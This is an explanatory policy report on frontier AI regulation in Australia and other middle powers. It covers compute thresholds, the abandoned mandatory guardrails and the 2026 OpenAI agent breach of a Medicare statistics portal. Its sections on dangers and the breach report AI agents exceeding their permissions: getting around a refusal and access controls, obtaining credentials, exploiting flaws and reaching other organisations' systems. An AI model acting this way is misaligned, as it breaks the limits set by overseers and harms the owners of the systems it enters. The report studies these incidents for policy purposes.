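# How Australia and other middle powers regulate frontier AI safety

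## Which countries are middle powers in AI, and what are they trying to regulate?

In writing about AI, a middle power is a state with significant economic or diplomatic influence but no leading developer of the most capable AI systems. Australia, Canada, South Korea and Singapore all qualify, though some fit the definition better than others. Their people and businesses use systems built by a few American and Chinese companies, and their governments have spent several years working out what they can ask those companies to do.

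Middle powers are trying to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best model of 2024 would no longer qualify. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write prose, program, answer medical questions and operate other software, whereas an older AI product might only have read number plates. A model gets most of its abilities in training, when a company's computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to fit a huge body of text and other data. Services later built on the model inherit those abilities, including the unwelcome ones.

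### Who trains frontier models, and on whose computers

The companies that train these models are called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their Chinese rivals include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Nobody keeps an official list of frontier models. The closest substitute is a database of "notable" models, which the research group Epoch AI picks by hand for technical advances, historical importance or heavy citation. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index survey, draws on this database. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, the United States produced 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom produced one each. OpenAI alone produced 19 and Google 12.

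These numbers are rough. The web version of the Stanford HAI chapter gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, probably because Epoch keeps adding models to the database. A model also counts towards a country if a single author works there, and a notable model can be well short of the frontier. If anything, the list overstates how many countries develop frontier models.

Computing power is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, with the rest spread across all other countries. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, says the American share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI calculated from chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and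 Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total capacity at the end of 2025.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a data centre's location does not determine who uses it, because customers rent much of its computing capacity remotely. A large data centre outside Sydney, for example, might run an American company's model for users in Jakarta.

### Where the label strains

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Some define it by military and economic strength, others by how a state behaves in international bodies or describes itself. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), a report from Carnegie and the Foundation for American Innovation, applies it to nations with strong institutions and industry but no capacity to develop frontier AI.

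*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses two criteria to identify middle powers. First, by outside estimates, no developer headquartered in the jurisdiction had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by 30 July 2026. Second, the jurisdiction must have some influence as a market, a regional rule-maker or a participant in international talks. Wealth is not a criterion, so the list includes Kenya and Nigeria as well as Germany and Japan. Canada and France are borderline cases because Cohere and Mistral AI train general-purpose models there, but both companies are below the compute threshold.

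South Korea fits the label of middle power least well. It came third in Stanford's count, with four of its models coming from a single company, LG, and it leads the world in AI patents per person. It depends on foreign AI developers, but they also depend on it, because South Korean firms make much of the memory that AI chips need. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* reports that the country's AI-related exports in the first two months of 2026 were 105% higher than a year earlier.

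Singapore would hardly count as a middle power by size alone, since it has about six million people and little weight as a market. But it and Switzerland have the most AI researchers and developers per head of any country, around 110 per 100,000 inhabitants, and other governments pay attention to what Singapore publishes. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) classes both South Korea and Singapore as "technological swing states", middle powers that help to shape the contest between the United States and China. That description is fair for both countries but suits Australia less well.

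Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, think only a handful of states can train their own frontier models, because the cost of keeping up grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also advises middle powers against trying to match the United States or China in every area. Middle powers will therefore be regulating other countries' models for the foreseeable future.

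### The dangers at issue

Most AI policy deals with familiar harms such as biased hiring software, fake images and leaked personal data. The debate over frontier models is about three rarer and larger harms.

The first is cyber attack. A model that can find and exploit software flaws lets a few people, even unskilled ones, attack many targets at once. In July 2026 British and American government testers tried several models on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to cross. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the strongest American models crossed it in six or seven attempts out of ten, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, did so in one out of ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to see their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have had a harder time. The Australian government has warned its agencies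 that the time attackers need to exploit a flaw is shrinking from days to hours, according to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*.

Another concern is that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Specialists call this help "uplift", and also use the term for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system, or that the system gets around their oversight. Nobody has seen this on a large scale, but there are small precursors. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An agent is a model that carries out a task step by step on its own, with access to other software.

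Schwab and colleagues treat help with building weapons and loss of control as risks specific to advanced general-purpose AI, because narrow systems do not pose them. A program that scores loan applications, for example, can be unfair but will not help anyone culture a pathogen.

### Rules on use and rules on developers

A government can regulate deployers, the organisations that use an AI system or offer a service built on one, or developers, the companies that train the models. A hospital that uses a model to sort incoming patients is a deployer, and a rule on use might require it to keep a doctor in charge of the decision. A rule on developers might require a company to test its model for dangerous abilities before release, guard it against theft, or report serious incidents to the authorities.

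Middle powers have mostly chosen to regulate those who deploy AI systems rather than those who develop them. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions and found that prohibitions target what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Only 22% of the provisions they recorded were in binding law. As of 30 July 2026, no jurisdiction outside the European Union had a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, or a binding duty to report serious incidents.

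Middle powers have good reasons to prefer regulating deployment. A hospital that uses AI, for example, is in the country and already answers to a regulator, which knows whom to contact there. Schwab and colleagues describe how even voluntary guidance from a financial supervisor has force, because a bank that ignores it can expect the supervisor to raise the matter at their next meeting. They also set out at length the sceptical case of Anton Leicht, who goes further and argues that governing deployment is the only tractable option for states without a frontier developer. In his view, even the EU's attempt to constrain developers has faltered.

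But some dangers arise before there is any deployer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had reduced the safeguards on several of its most capable models for an internal evaluation and run them in a test environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data. Even if Hugging Face had been based in Melbourne, an Australian rule on medical or hiring software would not have applied to anyone, because no Australian organisation was using the models.

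Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue". They blame the people who lowered the safeguards and failed to seal the test environment, and they class the episode as a failure of containment and deployment. That seems right, and it suggests that a rule on use could be extended to cover a developer's internal testing. But the rule would then effectively regulate developers, and it would have to bind a company in San Francisco. Australia has had its own case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

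### Why laws count arithmetic

Legislators have to specify which developers a rule covers. They do not want to burden a university laboratory or a start-up with duties meant for OpenAI, and they cannot list models by name because the list changes every month. Many have settled on training compute as the criterion. This is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

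There are two common ways to work it out. One starts from the model. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. So for a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The other way is to calculate from the hardware. Ten thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in total, nearly the same as the first estimate.

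That hypothetical model would fall between two legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. South Korea also has a threshold.

Compute thresholds are practical because developers have to budget for computing power, so they know roughly where a model will fall before training begins, whereas nobody can be sure what it can do until it has been trained and tested. A high threshold also exempts small firms more or less automatically. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* notes that 10²³ FLOP already costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. At the same price per operation, reaching California's threshold would cost hundreds of millions.

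However, a fixed threshold is a crude measure of danger. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that matches xAI's Grok 4 fairly closely on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to more careful selection of its training data. As such methods improve, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models.

Secrecy makes compute harder for an outside government to estimate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of their largest models, and the calculations above depend on those numbers. When estimators have neither hardware details nor a description of the model, they resort to inferring its compute from its test scores. This is circular, because compute was supposed to be a proxy for ability.

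### The company is somewhere else

Ordinary regulation relies on the regulator being near the business it regulates. A food inspector can walk into a restaurant's kitchen, and an owner who refuses entry can lose the licence. For middle powers, the companies that build frontier models are abroad. They have their headquarters in San Francisco or Hangzhou, where most of their senior engineers work and their executives decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Their chips are usually in American or Chinese data centres.

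A foreign AI developer may well have a subsidiary in Sydney or Seoul, which the government there can tax, inspect and fine. Schwab and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they say that middle powers must govern models made by companies they "cannot license or tax". Liu and Turobov (2026) note in *AI supply chain country report* that a government's options depend partly on whether a firm has its headquarters in the country or only operates there, and that neither link by itself gives the government control. A local sales office, for example, does not decide how the company tests its next model.

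The government that hosts the company can act far more directly. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

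## What were Australia's ten guardrails, and why were the mandatory ones dropped?

Australia's first general rules for AI covered everyone from the company that trains a model to the clinic or bank that uses it. On 5 September 2024 the government published a voluntary version for immediate use and proposed making nearly the same practices compulsory for risky uses of AI and for general-purpose models. Shorter guidance replaced the voluntary version a little over a year later. The compulsory version never reached Parliament, and in December 2025 the government chose to rely on existing law instead.

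The proposal grew out of a public consultation in 2023. In January 2024 the government reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm. It appointed a temporary group of experts to advise on mandatory rules and had officials write a voluntary standard in the meantime.

### The ten practices

In Australian policy a guardrail is a practice for developing or using AI safely. There are ten in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) and ten in the proposal for compulsory rules, the same department's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). The first nine have identical headings in the two documents. In plainer words, an organisation has to:

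1. decide who is accountable for its AI, plan how to comply with the law, and publish the arrangements;
2. identify the risks and reduce them, repeatedly rather than once;
3. protect the system, and know the quality and origin of its data;
4. test the system before use and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure that a person can understand the system and step in;
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, talks to them or generates what they see;
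7. give people a way to challenge what the system does to them;
8. share information with the other organisations in the supply chain;
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance;
10. in the voluntary version, consult the people whom the system affects, or, in the compulsory version, carry out a conformity assessment.

A conformity assessment checks that a product meets its legal requirements before it goes on the market. Under the proposal, the developer, an outside assessor or a government body could carry out the assessment. The organisation would then get a certificate to show the public, and would have to repeat the assessment periodically and after any change that affected compliance. The voluntary standard doesn't include conformity assessments, but the department advised firms to prepare for them by improving their records and tests.

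The voluntary and mandatory guardrails had matching headings, but only the mandatory ones would have created legal duties, and two of their provisions were aimed at frontier developers. Guardrail 4, on testing, would have required developers of general-purpose models to do adversarial testing, which means attacking their own models to find dangerous abilities. The voluntary standard also recommended this. Guardrail 9, on records, would have required any organisation training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous abilities to disclose the training run to the Australian government. An American executive order then in force had a similar requirement. These two provisions came closest to addressing cyber attack, biological weapons and loss of control, while most of the other guardrails would apply equally well to hiring software.

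The department wrote the voluntary standard mainly for deployers, who make up most of the Australian businesses using AI and, by their own account, most needed the help. It left the more complex guidance for developers to a later version. Since most deployers buy their AI from someone else, *The 10 guardrails*, the web edition, includes procurement advice for most of the guardrails. It advises buyers to agree with the supplier on testing, oversight and incident reporting, and to put the agreement in the contract. Unlike the voluntary standard, a contract can bind a company in San Francisco. But the buyer needs enough bargaining power to get these terms, and a suburban clinic with a few subscriptions probably has to accept the supplier's usual ones.

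### A hospital buys a triage tool

A public hospital in Brisbane might want software that reads nurses' notes on arriving patients and suggests who should see a doctor first. It could buy the tool from a Melbourne firm that runs it on a frontier model rented from an American company. Both companies would be developers under the proposal, because the department defined a developer as anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. The hospital would be the deployer.

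The hospital has to do much of the work. It must put a competent person in charge of the tool, and the department warns leaders that they cannot outsource their accountability. It must also consider what could go wrong in its own emergency department. The tool might rank a heart attack below a sprained wrist, or do worse with notes that a nurse took through an interpreter. For each harm, the hospital sets a measurable limit, such as the maximum share of urgent patients the tool may rank as non-urgent, and then tests the tool against it. The hospital keeps monitoring the tool after launch because a model's performance can drift.

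Nurses need training to recognise a bad ranking and overrule it. The hospital should tell patients that software helped rank them, and give them somewhere to complain. It also lists the tool in an inventory, with its purpose, test results and known risks, and reports failures to the Melbourne firm.

Some of this depends on facts that the hospital cannot find out. The department advises testing on data that the model did not see in training, but only the American company knows what it trained the model on. Only that company can say whether the training data had too few Aboriginal patients, or which weaknesses its own tests found. The Melbourne firm can only describe its own software and pass on what the American company has told it.

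Guardrail 8, on sharing information along the supply chain, was meant to fix this. Under the voluntary standard, developers should tell deployers as much as possible about a system's abilities, limits, test results, known risks, training data and security, while protecting commercially sensitive information. The proposal would have required this, again with an allowance for trade secrets. What the hospital learned would have depended on how a regulator interpreted that allowance. The interpretation would probably have mattered a good deal, because the leading developers already keep the size and training data of several of their models secret.

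The hospital might also unintentionally become a developer, with the heavier duties that brings, if it retrained the model on its own patients' records. The department asked for views on how much a deployer should be able to modify a model before taking on those duties.

A triage tool may well be a medical device too. If so, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, already covers it. In 2023 guidance that the department quotes, the TGA told makers of such software to understand and demonstrate the sources and quality of the text used to train and test a model. The Melbourne firm therefore already has to account for the American company's data, but the guidance doesn't oblige the American company to help unless it sells a medical device itself.

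### Take-up, and a shorter list

It is hard to tell how many firms followed the voluntary guardrails. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, drew its evidence from submissions rather than a survey. Its report *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) cites sixteen organisations, including Microsoft, Telstra, the Commonwealth Bank and the University of Melbourne, to show that larger organisations already follow similar practices. These organisations chose to write in and described their own conduct. If they already did similar things, the standard may have changed little. The Commission thought the guardrails were most valuable for smaller businesses with no formal procedures for managing risk, and none of the sixteen looks like one of those.

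The Commission does have figures for AI use, but they don't measure whether firms had heard of the guardrails. According to a tracker run by the National AI Centre, a government body, 82% of firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 33% of firms with four employees or fewer.

On 21 October 2025 the government published its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which replaced the ten guardrails with six essential practices. The department called it "updated and simplified guidance". The shorter list is probably better for small businesses, but it also weakened the link to the proposed mandatory duties. In 2024 the department had told firms that the standard showed what future legislation might look like, and that their records might one day be used in a conformity assessment. The six practices no longer matched the ten proposed duties one for one, and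 by December the government was no longer proposing those duties.

### What counted as high risk

The compulsory guardrails would have applied in high-risk settings, and a system could qualify by its use or by being a general-purpose model. To judge a use, the department wanted organisations to weigh the risk of harm to:

- a person's human rights;
- a person's physical or mental health or safety;
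- a person's legal position or reputation, or something similarly significant, such as access to essential services;
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law.

They would then consider how severe and widespread the harm could be. The hospital's triage tool would easily count as high-risk. Software that decides whether a job applicant's CV is good enough would also count, but software that fills in payroll forms from timesheets would not. A program that draws up staff rosters might, because it could keep giving unworkable shifts to people who care for children or parents.

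The EU's AI Act and Canada's bill instead listed the high-risk uses. A list is easier for a firm to check, but it can catch harmless tools in the listed fields and miss new uses. General principles avoid both problems by making each firm judge its own product, but this left people unsure which products counted as high-risk. The Reserve Bank of Australia made no recommendations in its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, but it asked for clarity on the definition of high-risk AI, including what the department meant by a general-purpose model.

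The department defined a general-purpose model as one that people can put to many uses, either directly or after adapting it, a definition based on the Canadian bill's. It proposed to cover such models as a class because judging a system by its use requires knowing the use, and nobody can list everything that people will do with the model behind ChatGPT. A model may also have abilities that its developer did not plan. The department argued that by the time a harm became foreseeable, it might be too late to prevent it. A developer would therefore have to address the risks in all the uses it could foresee, while each deployer would address the risks of its own use.

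The department was less clear about which models the guardrails would cover. In one passage it limited the category to advanced, highly capable models, but in another it proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models. Its definition would cover a small free model that a student runs on a laptop. It did ask whether to set a threshold based on training compute, and suggested 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, or 10²⁶, which California later adopted.

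The Productivity Commission objected that the proposal could capture common tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. From a frontier safety perspective, this is an odd objection, because a rule on general-purpose AI has most reason to cover the models behind those tools.

### Three legal routes

The guardrails needed legislation behind them, and the department described three ways to provide it.

The government could amend the laws for each sector. Health officials, for example, would add the guardrails to therapeutic goods law, and the Treasury would add them to financial law. Businesses already know these laws and the people who enforce them, and the government could learn as it went. But some agencies would take longer than others, some might never act, and their definitions could end up inconsistent. Regulators could require checks before a product went on sale only where their existing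 law allowed it, as therapeutic goods law does.

A framework law would have been tidier, because Parliament would have written the definitions and guardrails once and businesses would have faced the same wording everywhere. But the definitions and guardrails would have had no force until Parliament amended another law to refer to them. Existing regulators would have enforced them with their existing penalties, and the gaps between sectors would have remained.

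An Australian AI Act would bind developers and deployers directly, under a new AI regulator or an existing one with wider powers. Where a sector's own law was already as strict, that law would prevail, so the TGA could continue to regulate the hospital's triage tool. The department acknowledged that a new Act could add complexity and that setting up a regulator would take time and money.

The choice among the three options mattered far more for frontier developers than for hospitals or banks, which would have a regulator under any of them. The department had found that many existing laws put their duties on the organisations that use AI, and it conceded that a framework law might therefore fail to reach developers. Only an AI Act would include powers written for that purpose. The department did not formally choose an option, but it leaned towards the Act in its analysis. The model for the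 Act was the Canadian bill, which died in early 2025 when Canada's Parliament closed before an election.

### How the proposal lapsed

The consultation lasted a month. Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024), in *Taking responsibility*, reported 275 published submissions by 17 October. The rules had seemed fairly close at the launch, when Abbott (2024), in *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, wrote that they "could soon apply".

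Several respondents agreed that there was a problem to solve. The Law Council of Australia, in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), considered the proposals paper thoughtfully prepared. The academics Angus, Bailo and colleagues, in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), agreed with the department that Australia's laws and enforcement systems were not fit for purpose. Reddy, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Response to proposals paper on introducing mandatory guardrails for AI*, supported a risk-based approach and named health care among the high-risk fields. These few submissions from lawyers and academics do not represent all 275, and businesses were less enthusiastic.

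Ed Husic led the proposal as minister for industry and science. Henry Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, writes that the process "evaporated" when Tim Ayres replaced Husic in a May 2025 cabinet reshuffle.

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission advised the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails, which brought them back to ministers as a productivity issue. According to Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI*, the advice came in the third of five interim reports that the Commission released before a roundtable on economic reform.

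The Productivity Commission wanted the government to start with gap analyses. Each agency would examine how people use AI in its field, whether that use adds to the risk of serious harm, and whether existing law, perhaps with better enforcement, already deals with it. The Commission wanted any remaining gap filled by a law that applies regardless of the technology, with AI-specific rules only as a last resort. A general law against hiring discrimination, for instance, should cover both biased managers and biased programs.

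The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* argues that gap analyses are important, but that delay could expose people to significant harm while officials carry them out. In submissions to the Productivity Commission, business groups generally wanted to wait for the gap analyses. Many other participants thought AI was moving too fast for that, and some welcomed the analyses but not the pause.

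The government dropped the mandatory guardrails in its National AI Plan of December 2025. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the department wrote that existing laws would remain the foundation and that each regulator would stay responsible for AI harms in its own field, with advice from a new AI safety institute. It added that "the government will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. The chapter has nothing about the mandatory guardrails. Fifteen months earlier, the same department had called the regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Fraser complains that the government never acknowledged the contradiction and dropped the proposal "with almost no explanation".

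The Productivity Commission's final report came too late to affect the plan. It is dated 10 December, and the Commission released it on 19 December, according to the law firm Mallesons' summary, *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*. The report welcomed a decision the government had already made. If the Commission did change ministers' minds, it did so with its interim report in August. The May reshuffle fits the timing just as well, and the government has explained so little that nobody outside it can say which mattered more.

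### The case for relying on existing law

The hospital's triage tool illustrates the Productivity Commission's concern about duplicate regulation. If the tool is a medical device, its maker already has to satisfy the TGA, and a second assessment under an AI law might be costly and reveal nothing new. The TGA reviewed its own legislation in 2025 and found it largely appropriate for AI. The Commission also noted that the guardrails regulate processes, such as testing and record-keeping, and so do not directly prevent harm. A hospital could comply with all ten and still use a tool that gives low priority to a patient having a heart attack.

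The department had expected duplication, so its version of an AI Act would give way to any sector law that was already as strict. But officials would need a gap analysis to learn what each sector's law covers before they could write those exemptions, so the Commission was probably right that the analysis should come first. That was a reason to pause work on the mandatory guardrails, but the government dropped them altogether.

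The complaint about processes is weaker. A law that regulates outcomes mostly acts after the harm is done, through penalties and lawsuits. The department wanted preventive rules because AI can spread harm quickly and some of that harm could be catastrophic.

The Productivity Commission was also concerned about cost. It estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to Australia's economic output over ten years, and feared that heavy regulation would reduce that gain. Its main evidence came from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. In one survey, companies with at least 5,000 employees had spent more than US$3 million on average to comply. Other researchers found that technology venture investment in Europe fell by 24% relative to the United States, and that the number of new apps entering the market halved.

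Those are large effects, but the privacy law applies to almost any business that holds personal data, while the guardrails would have covered high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The Commission also cautions that most of the evidence is short-term and that the effects may have faded as firms adapted.

Some businesses told the Commission that the uncertainty itself was doing damage. The AIIA, an industry association, described a "wait-and-see" effect on investment. MYOB, which makes accounting software, wanted to know the timetable, the definition of a high-risk setting and who in the supply chain would bear legal responsibility. Now that the proposal has been dropped, the first two questions no longer apply, but legal responsibility is still unclear. The department reported in the National AI Plan that businesses often feel unsure about their liability when they adopt AI, and it promised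 to clarify how existing laws apply.

The Productivity Commission also argued that Australia, which imports much of its AI, should follow international rules rather than invent its own, and that there was no international consensus to follow. It compared laws across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counting American states separately. Jurisdictions producing 49% of the OECD's economic output had passed no law specific to AI, those producing 35% had a broad law, and those producing 16% had a narrow one.

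By the same count, just over half had passed something. California's law on frontier developers is in the narrow group, weighted by the size of California's economy. But the law matters much more for frontier safety than that weight reflects, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in California.

### What existing law leaves out

Defenders of the retreat can say that the evidence had changed since 2024. Like the TGA, the Treasury carried out a review, which found that Australians have the same consumer protections for AI products as for any others. This partly answers Fraser's charge of contradiction, because a government may change its mind after reassuring reviews. But these reviews were about medical devices and consumer goods, so they give no reason to think that Australian law covers how a developer trains or tests a frontier model.

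Gap analyses were also unlikely to reveal that gap. The Productivity Commission wanted each regulator to examine its own field, but no regulator's field covers an escape from a developer's internal test, like the one that reached Hugging Face. The Commission would also allow AI-specific rules only for particular uses.

The government partly addressed this in the National AI Plan. The department asked the new safety institute to study risks that arise from how developers build and train models, and asked regulators to report any gaps in the law to the institute. The institute might well notice the problem, but its job was to advise, so a developer could carry on as before.

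Some participants in the Productivity Commission's inquiry thought that existing law needed the guardrails to work properly, even in the sectors it already covers. Suppose a patient suspects that a hospital's triage tool ranks people like her too low. Discrimination is already unlawful, but she has little hope of proving it unless the hospital kept records of the rankings and the developer explained how the tool produces them. The Commission replied that not every law needs the guardrails to work, and that only a gap analysis could show where they would add something. That is a reasonable answer for a patient who has a regulator to turn to, provided that somebody does the analysis.

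In its report, the Commission accepts that specific technologies sometimes need their own rules, and gives cars as an example. A vehicle must meet the Australian Design Rules before anyone can import it, because general laws would not do enough about design defects. This example suits frontier models better than the Commission's recommendations do, since a frontier model is also a foreign product whose faults the local user cannot repair. But customs officers cannot hold a model at the port as they can a car, because it arrives over the internet.

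Defenders of dropping the mandatory guardrails could fairly argue that they would have done little about frontier models. The guardrails mostly covered ordinary high-risk uses, and developers might have been allowed to assess their own compliance. The department left enforcement to depend on which legal route the government chose. The government never chose one, so nobody knows what would have happened to an American company that ignored the guardrails. Dropping them probably hurt job applicants, borrowers and patients more than it hurt frontier safety.

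Even so, dropping the mandatory guardrails meant dropping the duties to test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities and to disclose large training runs. The National AI Plan did not replace them with any binding duties on developers. Eleven months later, the government announced that it would impose some binding duties.

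## What did the OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal reveal?

In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026), replying to a Senate inquiry into AI, repeated that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI's risks. Two months later an experimental AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a Medicare statistics portal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent apparently did little harm, but nobody in the Australian government knew about the breach for almost three months. When ministers found out, they had to set up a task force to examine whether OpenAI had broken any law.

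### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI had asked the agent to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The model was only for training and evaluation, and it lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine based on released government emails, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The agent first tried to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and failed. It then got past the access controls on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, and retrieved both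 public and non-public data. OpenAI later said that its models' activity had also involved sites or systems linked to the Victorian health department and a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

The portal is separate from Medicare's other systems and mostly holds totals that researchers use, such as spending by region. OpenAI wrote in its email to Services Australia that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. The government has also said that the agent did not reach medical histories, individual claims or bank details. SBS News' *OpenAI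 agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese first announced the breach, he said only that nobody believed "at this stage" that the agent had accessed personal information. The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, was still investigating.

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the incident "relatively minor". Albanese agreed that its direct effects were minor but considered it serious because the next one might happen somewhere more sensitive. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that he described the agent as not malicious, and said it had met a refusal and found a way round it.

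That behaviour is more worrying than the data it obtained. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Pearlman that tests of agents should examine how an agent goes about a task as well as whether it completes it. This run might have passed a test that checked only the final figure for skin medicines.

### Who knew, and when

On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in Parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. The dates below are in Australian eastern time, but official statements usually use the California date for the breach, 18 June.

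| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal. |
| July | Other OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI begins to review its models' past activity. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare incident internally. |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tip-offs from the public. |
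| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox. |
| 14 September | They start checking whether the flaw is real, and their chief gives other technology executives a first warning. |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and report it to the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre. |
| By 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials. |
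| 24 September | Albanese, in New York for the UN General Assembly, reveals the breach and says he has complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. His department starts a rapid review. |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises. |
| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appears before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. |
| 10 November | The government publishes the review's 18 recommendations. |

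OpenAI does not seem to have known about the breach for the first 54 days. It found the incident only when it searched past records of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began doing after the Hugging Face break-in. If that second, more conspicuous accident had not happened, OpenAI might never have found the first.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by then. About three weeks later, in early September, Marles travelled to California to meet Altman and other technology executives about working together on their most advanced models. Although OpenAI had that kind of access to ministers, it chose to report the break-in to a public tip-off address in the middle of the Australian night.

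The government then added to the delay. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, although it offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

In 2024 the national auditor had already found Services Australia's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", as Information Age reported at the time. Marles said in November that the rapid review showed Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections" and agencies among the best in the world. That is hard to reconcile with the emails. An agent looking for a spending figure found a security hole in a government server, and the agency that ran the server learned of it from the agent's owner.

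### OpenAI's account

In its public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its models accessed government websites in unauthorised ways and that it should have responded better. The company describes the breach as a new kind of cyber incident and an emerging global challenge. It promises money for Australia's cyber defences and a local response task force, and offers to help work out how developers and governments should identify and disclose such incidents.

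At the October hearing, Kwon conceded that OpenAI had mishandled the breach and told the committee it had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Altman did not attend. Albanese, who had been angry about the delay, said OpenAI had been "very constructive and open" since the disclosure, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

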